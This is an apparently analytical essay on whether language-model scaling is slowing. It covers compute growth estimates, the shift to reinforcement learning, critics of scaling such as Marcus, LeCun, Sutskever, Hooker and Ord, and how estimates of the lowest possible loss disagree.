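A frontier training run is too expensive to repeat many times, so one bad decision can spoil a generation of models. A software fault or a badly chosen training schedule can leave a model with a higher loss than its compute should have achieved. Because the token budget is fixed, including more of one kind of text leaves less room for others, and a developer who misjudges the proportions gets a model that is weak at the tasks its users need. Developers can fix these problems by finding the mistake and training again.

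The public evidence about recent failures is thin. According to rumour, the run behind GPT-4.5 went wrong in some way. The evidence about GPT-5.2 is slightly better. When outsiders tested OpenAI's models on events from different periods, GPT-5.2 did much worse on the year from mid-2024 to mid-2025 than on earlier years. This points to a fault in mid-training, a stage in which developers update a base model with newer text. GPT-5.4 did well on early 2025, which would fit with OpenAI having fixed the fault. But GPT-5.2 may have learned about these events and failed to report them because it answered as if it were still mid-2024.

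Hoffmann and colleagues could test their diagnosis of the pre-2022 mistake by training models that avoided it. Nobody outside the companies can run such a test for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2. A failed training run also explains only one company's disappointing results. If several developers slow down together, they must have made the same mistake, as they did before 2022, or their slowdowns must have some other common cause.

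### Money that moved to reinforcement learning

The change in spending is a cause that developers did share. A company with limited chips should use them where extra spending improves its models most, and from late 2024 that was usually reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was also cheaper to develop, because researchers could work out the methods on small models before applying them to large ones. A company that makes this choice can improve its products while keeping the same base model. Its pretraining loss then stops falling, as it did between GPT-4o and o1, and someone who looks only at loss may conclude that scaling has failed.

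An estimate that circulated at the end of 2025 put post-training at about 30 times the marginal efficiency of pretraining. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, and by then it was largely reinforcement learning. The estimate came without a calculation. It was based on the observation that the largest pretraining runs of the period, at 3 or 4 × 10^26 FLOP, had produced models that lost out to others with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better post-training. This supports the claim that post-training was more efficient at the margin, but not the specific figure of 30.

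Kaplan's comparison of Anthropic's index scores with pretraining losses allows a rough check. o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored 10 points above it. If compute alone produced both gains, a ratio of 30 would mean that o1's reinforcement learning used about a nineteenth as much compute as GPT-4.5's additional pretraining. This is possible, but OpenAI has published neither amount. The comparison also leaves out the extra compute o1 uses to answer each question.

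Any such advantage should shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises a model's total training compute by only 9 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Some developers may have quickly approached the point where reinforcement learning takes half. xAI made Grok 4 by adding reinforcement learning to Grok 3, and in a 2025 conversation Sevilla and Edelman, two researchers at Epoch AI, judged only that the addition took less compute than Grok 3. Reinforcement learning also yields little information per hour of computing, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score, while pretraining corrects it on every token. If the gains that need little compute run out, larger pretraining runs should again become the better use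 of compute.

### How fast computing power is growing

Under a scaling law, slower growth in compute means slower progress even if nothing else goes wrong. Most published estimates of this growth come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from satellite images, building permits, chip sales and company statements. It collects its findings in *AI scaling* and *AI data centers*, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the leading companies' computing power. The table gives the main rates.

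| What is growing | Rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | About 5 times a year (likely range 4 to 6) | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | Doubling every 7 months, or 3.3 times a year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre, since mid-2024 | Doubling every 10 months, or 2.3 times a year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
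| Computing power added worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | About 2.5 times a year | Estimate, Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 times a year, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times a year | Estimate from the disclosed power, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, 2023 to 2026 | About 4 times a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |

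Construction of the largest sites shows no sign of slowing. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems had previously doubled every nine months. But growth in the capacity added worldwide fell from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant.

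Training compute has grown faster than the largest data centres partly because training runs have become longer. Their duration rose by 26 to 50 per cent a year, and Epoch AI expects this to slow to 10 to 20 per cent through 2030. A company that trains for more than about six months risks releasing a model built with outdated chips and methods. Sevilla and Edelman expected training compute to grow by only 2.5 to 3 times a year once runs stopped getting longer. At 2.5 times a year, the hundredfold increase that halves the reducible loss takes five years, compared with just under three at the old rate of 5 times. If the engineering view is right, gains from pretraining should therefore slow in the late 2020s, unless better methods make up the difference.

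### Whether the growth can last until 2030

In a 2024 report, Epoch AI noted plans for data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. In 2026, it estimated that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached the lower end of that range, at about 1.1 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, judged that scaling could continue to the end of the decade. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, according to Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, though the conclusions are the authors' own. If trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of 2025, or about 4 times more each year, and would require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Sevilla and Edelman expected slower growth, with an increase of between 100 and 240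 times over five years, but they still thought a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030 was likely.

Epoch AI is more guarded in its May 2026 newsletter on frontier companies' compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow their compute faster than the industry that supplies them because together they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry does. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because companies would keep adding chips even with flat spending, and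 the chips would keep improving.

Money is also getting tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. But in an August case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Very large data centres also take one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies have to commit money long before they know how well the next models will work.

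The engineering view's largest concession is that removing every bottleneck would only return models to the power law, under which steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. If spending levelled off and chips stopped improving, the stock of chips would grow by the same amount each year. A stock that doubled in the first year would take two more years to double again, and four more to double a third time.

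### Can a bottleneck always be found afterwards?

The most serious objection is that this explanation can excuse any disappointing model, because memory, network links, electricity and text are always scarce somewhere. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that a lack of compute or data does not disprove the scaling law, because only a change in how loss depends on compute could do that. This is correct, but it means that no slowdown caused by a shortage can count against the law. The essay also suggests a practical test, that scaling laws fail once developers can no longer use them to make better models. By that test, a bottleneck that nobody can remove is as serious as a limit in the data.

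Defenders of the engineering view can reply that progress should recover as each cause is removed. The memory explanation gives the most specific prediction, because hardware reaches companies at different times. By the outside estimate, Google's latest chips should make it practical to serve models with about 30 trillion parameters from late 2026 or early 2027, while Nvidia's systems probably won't do so until about 2029. If memory is what holds models back, companies with access to Google's chips should pull ahead in the meantime, so if those that depend on Nvidia keep up, memory probably wasn't the main constraint.

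If a fault made a training run fail, the run should reach its planned loss when the developer repeats it without the fault. If the shift to reinforcement learning kept pretraining loss from falling, loss should fall again when companies return to larger pretraining runs. OpenAI reports a fall in loss since GPT-4, which is at least consistent with that. The objection does not apply to the data-movement explanation, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their threshold before anyone was known to have reached it.

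These predictions are only useful if developers state the expected loss before training. A new model usually comes with new chips, new data and new methods, so its success does not show which change removed the constraint. Chinchilla was convincing because it used the same total compute as Gopher. If a company now trains a larger model on adequate hardware, without known faults, and its loss is still above the curve, the bottlenecks described here will have failed to explain the slowdown. Anyone who then proposes another bottleneck should have to say in advance what removing it will achieve.

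## The case that the limit lies in the method, not in information

Some well-known critics think the problem is the training method itself, which fixing every bottleneck would leave unchanged. They argue that current models learn much less from their data than they could, or learn the wrong things from it, and that adding compute is a poor remedy. If they are right, a better method would remove the limit, though they disagree about what the current one lacks.

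### What text prediction may leave out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks learn patterns that work for familiar cases and fail on unfamiliar ones. For example, a network trained only on sums of numbers with up to three digits may learn to carry digits, which works for numbers of any length, or it may learn something closer to a table of answers, which fails on longer numbers. Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a network with program code for handling explicit rules. He predicted that enlarging models would not by itself produce general intelligence. In an older essay, he also suggested that some abilities, such as understanding what a speaker implies, might not improve with scale at all.

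Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that Marcus told an interviewer companies have quietly taken his advice since late 2023 by surrounding their models with conventional programming. This program, called the harness, controls what information reaches the model and carries out the actions the model requests. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4 per cent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop of requests and actions.

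However, the number of lines does not show where the ability comes from. In the expert systems of the 1980s, hand-written rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In today's systems, as Infobae points out, the model supplies the knowledge, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory. The harness makes a network more useful but does not necessarily give it the kind of reasoning Marcus thinks it lacks.

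OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a better test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out, it scored 63 per cent with the standard harness and 99 per cent with another. In one environment it kept a compact written record of the level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of the mechanisms and the effect of each control. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade.

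The result supports Marcus on the value of symbols, but it may count against his view of where they have to come from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. If that account is complete, a large network learned to write and use symbolic records without anyone building a symbolic component into it. Marcus notes that little is known about how the system works, and he thinks the main open question is how robust the new ability is. He expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer. At the end of 2024 he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks, and when Astra appeared, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

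There is also some small-scale evidence for hybrids of neural and non-neural solvers. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a puzzle solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public version of the older ARC-AGI-2 test, for a small fraction of a cent per task. Combined with a purely neural solver, it reached 31.53 per cent on a competition leaderboard, and they report that the combination beat either solver alone.

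Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that predicting words, as language models do, does not give a system the working model of the world it needs to foresee the effects of its actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses what it observes into an abstract state and predicts that state instead of every word or pixel. When predicting video of a windy street, it can ignore the fluttering leaves and keep track of an approaching car, whereas a system that predicts every pixel has to account for each leaf. A robot using a version of this design learned to move unfamiliar objects on command.

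LeCun's view implies that models trained mainly on text will stay unreliable at long tasks that depend on cause and effect. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a strong version of this view, because the model had to discover how its actions changed an unfamiliar environment. Astra can also finish Portal, a puzzle game set in a simulated physical space, in a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. But players have written about Portal for years, and games are much simpler environments than kitchens or factories. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has yet to show that its approach works better. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon and described some of the alternatives as still largely theoretical.

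### Learning more from less

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, attributes the weakness to how models generalise. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and probably has the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but with even more practice. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind. That would help explain why a model with excellent scores can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

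One objection is that people only seem to learn from little data because evolution has already given them much of what they need. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but already has excellent eyesight. He doubts that it explains mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and concludes that people have a better way of learning. Evolution might still have supplied general abilities that people also use for mathematics. Sutskever also raises the possibility that neurons do more computing than researchers think, in which case a method that learned like a person might need far more hardware than he hopes.

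Sutskever predicted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that progress would again depend on new ideas. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the losses that OpenAI published for its base models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Sutskever was right about what was needed if research contributed more, but he underestimated scale if compute did. OpenAI has not published how much each contributed, so it is hard to say whether 2026 bears out his prediction.

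Marcus's complaint about uneven ability has held up better. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, in the newsletter thezvi, reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. Marcus also thought that understanding this kind of implied meaning might not scale. The report relies on users' impressions rather than measurement, and OpenAI had claimed that the first Astra was substantially better at understanding users' intent.

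Sara Hooker, a former head of research at Cohere, points out in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) examined two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best smaller model. She credits cleaner data and better training techniques, which determine how much a developer gets from each unit of compute.

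The comparisons show that size is a poor guide to ability when methods differ, but not that size has stopped helping, because the small models are newer than the large ones they beat. A fair test would train a small and a large model using the same methods. A small model also doesn't necessarily need less training compute, since developers can train it on far more text. Some small models depend on large ones for their performance, because distillation, one technique on Hooker's list, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

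Hooker went further in early 2026, telling The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "scaling laws are broken now" and that she did not think anyone would quadruple the size of their model in the next year. She expected better returns from reinforcement learning and from compute used to answer questions. Her company, Adaption Labs, builds models that keep learning after release, so she has a stake in this view, as OpenAI does in the opposite one.

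Hooker's description fits OpenAI's earlier record fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training. The description fits 2026 badly, because the newer models have lower losses. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these losses as evidence that pretraining still improves models. But we can't infer a model's size from a lower loss, and OpenAI does not publish sizes, so Hooker's narrower prediction remains untested.

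### Whether information theory applies

A more radical objection is that the bounds from information theory describe how well a learner can predict data from some source, not how intelligent it is. Beren (2026) notes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that clean scaling laws exist only for the loss of models trained on a fixed distribution of data, while the industry has extended the word "scaling" to data quality, reinforcement learning and the length of a model's reasoning. The bounds' assumptions hold for a program that reads text but may fail for one that takes actions.

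One assumption is that the source is fixed and the learner can't choose what data it gets. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a sample melts, knowing that it melts at the highest. If it gets results for settings chosen at random, it will need about 1,500 results on average to be certain. If it chooses the settings itself, it can test the middle one, discard half the range and repeat, and it will finish in ten tests. Likewise, in Dębowski's toy language, a system that could ask about any fact would need only 85,000 questions to learn as many facts as a reader meets in a million random statements, and the slow power law would disappear.

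The theory also assumes that the test data comes from the same source as the training data. A network that has learned to carry digits and one that has memorised a table may have the same loss on sums of three-digit numbers, but only the first will get ten-digit sums right. A low loss on web text therefore does not guarantee success on a new task, which is Marcus's worry. For the same reason, a floor estimated on web text does not limit what a model can do on a new task.

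The theory does not account for how much computation a task takes. Two twelve-digit numbers determine their product, so its entropy is zero once they are known. A model that writes down the product in one go may still get it wrong. Using a calculator fixes the error without adding any information that the numbers did not already contain. The obstacle was computation, which entropy does not measure, although some researchers have proposed measures of information for learners with limited computation.

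Information theory also ignores meaning, which Claude Shannon deliberately set aside when he founded the field in 1948. Suppose a system running a drug trial receives a file with a million random fluctuations from a thermometer and one line that records whether the drug worked. The thermometer readings contain nearly all the file's entropy but almost none of its value. A model could lower its loss a great deal by predicting the readings slightly better, yet learn nothing about the drug. LeCun's design discards detail for much the same reason.

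Defenders of an information limit can reasonably reply that whatever a model learns by prediction is subject to the bounds on prediction, and that most of what a language model knows comes from pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as the creation of the AI and later techniques as ways of drawing out abilities it already has. If he is right, a bound on pretraining also limits the abilities that later techniques can draw out. Information theory also applies to systems that act. A yes-or-no experiment yields at most one bit, and identifying the melting point among 1,024 possibilities takes ten bits, so no strategy can guarantee finding it in fewer than ten tests.

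The reply shows that every learner is subject to some information limit, but not that the limit is the one estimated from text. The two melting-point systems have the same ten-bit requirement, yet one needs 150 times as many results as the other. A bound on a system that runs experiments would have to include what its experiments can reveal as well as what its training text contains. The original bound applies unchanged to tasks that consist of predicting existing text.

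### Ord's argument from cost

Scaling might also stop because nobody can afford the next step. Toby Ord's case rests on the early scaling law, in which halving the loss takes a million times the compute. His essay for Forethought defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Doubling accuracy therefore takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters, provided nothing else limits the model. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that developers had halved the loss once, that halving it again would take another million times the compute, and that if they wanted a third halving, "probably it's game over".

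Toby Ord finds the same pattern in released models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each noticeable improvement required roughly 70 times as much compute. Reasoning at length can also take a lot of compute. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he says a preview of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old could solve in minutes.

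The millionfold figure comes from a formula without a floor, and halving the reducible loss takes only about a hundredfold increase. Ord's treatment of better algorithms also seems too harsh. He cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but argues that this lowers only the constant in front of the power law, not the exponent. For a company, though, a constant that falls threefold every year has the same effect as a compute budget that triples every year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, it makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes under two years and a millionfold increase takes five and a half.

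Ord's argument is strongest on the money needed to sustain that rate of growth. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a training system on the present path would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If funding then stopped increasing, growth in compute would fall from 3.55 times a year to the 1.4 times that comes from cheaper chips. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, whether or not models were near a floor.

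Whether anyone pays for the next step in scaling depends on what it would achieve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that there may be thresholds, where a query costing $100,000 solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. By OpenAI's account, this stopped being hypothetical in 2026. The company says that Astra helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 went on to produce several important results. A small fall in loss can be very valuable if it crosses such a threshold, though a mathematical result alone does not pay for a data centre.

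The acceleration in OpenAI's loss curve is in progress per year, while Ord's argument concerns progress per dollar, so the curve cannot settle the matter without the cost of each model. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord's own forecast cannot be tested yet either. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, and he warned that reinforcement learning mainly improves tasks with answers that a program can check.

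The most direct challenge to Ord's view of algorithms is an experiment in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), which compares a standard design with one that adds parameters during training and finds that the second has a better exponent. To check this, the researchers trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of any run in their original fit. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted, and the advantage over the standard design widened with scale. Frontier models are far larger, so the gain may not hold at their scale. If it does, the steps that Ord considers unaffordable would become cheaper by a growing factor. Ord himself thinks someone may yet find a design with much stronger returns and run it in the data centres built for today's models, since people acquire general intelligence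 without reading the whole internet.

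## How far models are from the lowest possible loss

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted imply that 13 per cent of Chinchilla's loss was above the lowest possible loss, but nobody has measured that minimum. Estimates of the entropy of English, which go back to 1951, differ so much that current models could be very close to the minimum or very far from it.

Comparing the estimates requires a common unit. Loss in nats per token depends on how the developer splits text into tokens, because a long token is harder to predict than a short one. Dividing the loss by 0.693 converts nats to bits, and dividing the result by the average number of characters per token gives bits per character.

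### Guessing, betting and predicting

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English with a guessing game. A person read a passage and guessed the next character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each character took. An identical twin who always made the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the text from those numbers, so the numbers carry at least as much information as the text. If the person needed one guess 80 per cent of the time and two otherwise, the entropy of the numbers, and therefore of the text, would be at most 0.72 bits per character.

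Shannon estimated that English carries about 1 bit per character. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) compare this with the 4.8 bits each character would carry if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent of each other. By that comparison, about 80 per cent of English is redundant.

Counting guesses doesn't record how sure the person was. People who are 55 per cent and 99 per cent sure of a letter both get it on the first try. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King therefore asked people to bet. The bettor divides their capital among the 27 symbols, and whatever they put on the right one pays 27 for 1. Someone who always put half their capital on the right symbol would multiply it by 13.5 with every character. Betting half corresponds to a probability of one half, or 1 bit of surprise. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek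 (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that betting gives tighter bounds than guessing.

A language model spreads probability over the possible next tokens much as the bettor spreads capital, so its loss is an estimate of the same kind. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, on 925 stories from Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. At 3 to 4 characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. Using a smaller Llama model, Scheibner and colleagues counted about 4 characters per token in narrative text, which suggests a value near the lower end of that range.

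All such figures are upper bounds on the entropy of the text, because a model's loss includes its own errors as well as that entropy. No measured loss can rule out a lower entropy, because the loss alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the model's errors and how much from the unpredictability of the text.

Agreement between models doesn't remove this difficulty. Scheibner and colleagues tested four models with between 1 billion and about 8 billion parameters on web text, and three of them had almost the same loss when given more than a thousand characters of context. For three of the four, the model's uncertainty about the next token also closely matched its loss. That would happen if the models were very close to the true probabilities, but Scheibner and colleagues note other explanations. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30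 per cent of days, has exactly the right uncertainty on average but could make much better forecasts with a weather map. The three models also have similar designs and were trained on similar text, so they may miss the same patterns.

Zhong and colleagues also estimated the entropy of stories from their structure. They had language models divide each story into a few coherent chunks, then divide those chunks again, down to single tokens where possible. The chunk sizes looked much like those from repeatedly splitting texts at random into at most four pieces. That random process has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they had measured with Llama.

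This could set a lower bound on the entropy of text, because if a text determines how it divides, it must have at least as much entropy as its divisions. If stories divided at random in this way, a model with 70 billion parameters would already be almost at the lowest possible loss. But the comparison covers only the sizes of chunks at each level. Any pattern in how one division follows from another would lower the entropy of the divisions without changing those sizes. Zhong and colleagues conclude only that this structure may contribute a large part of the entropy of text.

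### Floors from fitted curves

Researchers estimate the lowest possible loss by fitting a scaling law to the losses of models of several sizes and extrapolating. The estimate therefore depends on the training runs, the fitting procedure and the formula they use.

A change in the fitting procedure alone raised the best-known estimate of the lowest possible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their training runs instead of adding them, which made the values so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best fit. They confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published formula did not match the data. Besiroglu and colleagues based their estimate of 1.82 on 240 of the runs and put its standard error at 0.03.

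The two fits give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, 1.94 with the original constants and 1.97 with the new ones. But the reducible loss, the part a better model could remove, is 0.247 (13 per cent of the total) in the original fit and 0.157 (8 per cent) in the new one. The standard error doesn't fully cover this kind of uncertainty, because it is calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right shape.

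Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about a thousand models and fitted a different formula, called Farseer, in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. The formula has no separate constant for the lowest possible loss. Its prediction of the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the scale of the runs used to fit it, was off by 0.47 per cent. Across several such tests its average error was 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. But if model size and data both grow without limit, Farseer gives a loss of about 0.002 bits per character, which would make text almost perfectly predictable.

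Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted both formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The older formula gave a floor of 0.2193, while Farseer gave 0.0000008. Both fitted the runs closely, with average errors of 1.03 and 0.82 per cent respectively. Luo and colleagues then trained a model with 2.27 billion parameters on 341 billion tokens, and its loss was 0.2538. About 14 per cent of that loss was reducible according to the older formula, and practically all of it according to Farseer.

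Farseer predicted the loss of that larger run to within about 0.1 per cent, while the older formula's prediction was 3.4 per cent too high. The older formula also overestimated the loss of two other large runs, which is some evidence that the floor is below 0.2193, but not that it is zero. In both versions of Farseer, the exponent on data shrinks toward zero as the model grows, so the predicted loss approaches the same limit however little data there is. Taken literally, this means that a large enough model trained on a single token would make almost perfect predictions. The formula describes the range in which Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested it, but it can't be right about that limit.

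The formula of Li and colleagues also predicts that a model with a trillion parameters and unlimited data would have a loss of about 0.10 bits per character on their test text. Developers could check this prediction sooner, using a model 40 times the size of the largest one used to test the formula.

Luo and colleagues argue from long contexts that the lowest possible loss is near zero, but their argument holds only for text that the model has already seen. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, a passage of 4,095 tokens will almost never occur twice, so each such passage has only one continuation and the next token looks certain. A lookup table could reach a loss of zero on that corpus, but the next token in new text can still be uncertain. If a long email ends with a meeting time, someone who has read it before knows the time, but a new reader doesn't, even though no other email begins the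 same way. Luo and colleagues measured their losses on code that they had kept out of training, so the relevant limit is the lowest possible loss on new text.

A more recent estimate uses models much closer to the frontier. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base reached a loss of 0.638 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. In plain English text, a byte is one character. Extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models gave a floor of 0.593, which would make 7 per cent of Kimi's loss reducible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, of which 13 per cent would be reducible. The paper also repeats its calculations with Kimi's loss as the floor, which would leave Kimi with no reducible loss and DeepSeek with 6.5 per cent. The true floor could be lower than 0.593.

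The table gives the figures for ordinary text in the same unit. The ranges for Hoffmann and colleagues and for Besiroglu and colleagues are based on an assumed 4 to 4.8 characters per token.

| Estimate | Text | Bits per character | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Printed English | About 1 | Estimate from human guesses |
| Zhong and colleagues, with Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit stories | 0.9 to 1.2 | Upper bound |
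| *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, with Kimi-K2-Base | Test text in 512-byte contexts | 0.64 | Upper bound |
| The same paper, from several models | The same | 0.59 | Extrapolated floor |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Their training text | 0.51 to 0.61 | Extrapolated floor |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same | 0.55 to 0.66 | Extrapolated floor |
| Li and colleagues, with Farseer | Web pages, books and academic papers | 0.002 | Limit of the formula |

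The rows describe different texts and different amounts of context, so their order is weak evidence of which method is best. Kimi's figure is lower than Llama's, but Kimi might not beat Llama by that much on the Reddit stories. Except for Farseer's, the extrapolated floors are fairly close together, at around 0.5 to 0.7. But most of them come from formulas of the same general shape, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

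### Why good fits can disagree about the floor

An invented example shows how this happens. Let x be compute relative to some starting point, and suppose that two researchers fit these curves to the same losses:

Curve A: loss = 1.5 + x^−0.10

Curve B: loss = 1.0 + 1.5 · x^−0.0586

| Relative compute, x | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 2.15 |
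| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.67 |
| No limit | 1.50 | 1.00 |

From x = 1 to x = 1,000 the curves differ by less than 0.02, which is easily lost in the noise of real training runs, even though their floors differ by 0.5. At x = 1,000, a quarter of the loss is reducible according to curve A and half of it according to curve B. After a further thousandfold increase in compute, the predictions still differ by only 0.08.

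The curves match because curve B's lower floor and its slower approach to that floor cancel out. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute on curve A and about 140,000 times on curve B. More generally, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how an error in the estimated floor is tied to errors in the curve's height and slope, and how extrapolation magnifies all of them.

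Estimates of the floor also vary in real experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) repeatedly fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely. The paper concludes that such an estimate is not reliable until the curve has begun to level off. The largest models that Henighan and colleagues trained on eight-by-eight-pixel photographs had reached that stage. If language models are still far from the floor, estimates of it are at their least reliable.

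At x = 10,000, the next tenfold step after the data ends, the curves give losses of 1.90 and 1.87, so a developer planning that step would probably make the same decision with either. The choice of curve becomes important when someone uses a fitted floor to argue that progress must soon end or can continue for a very long time.

### The floor depends on the context

Better curve fitting would still not produce a single loss floor for English, because the floor depends on how much context the model has. Majumdar distinguishes between uncertainty that more context would resolve, lowering the floor, and ambiguity that would remain.

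Suppose a model must write a clinic's appointment letter without being told the date. The appointment could be on any of four days, and the letter could end with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes". If all the possibilities are equally likely, the day adds 2 bits to the lowest possible loss and the ending adds 1 bit. Giving the model the clinic's diary lowers this floor from 3 bits to 1. Without the diary, the floor would still be 3 bits for a model a thousand times larger. Majumdar proves more generally that added context can lower the floor by at most its resolvable part.

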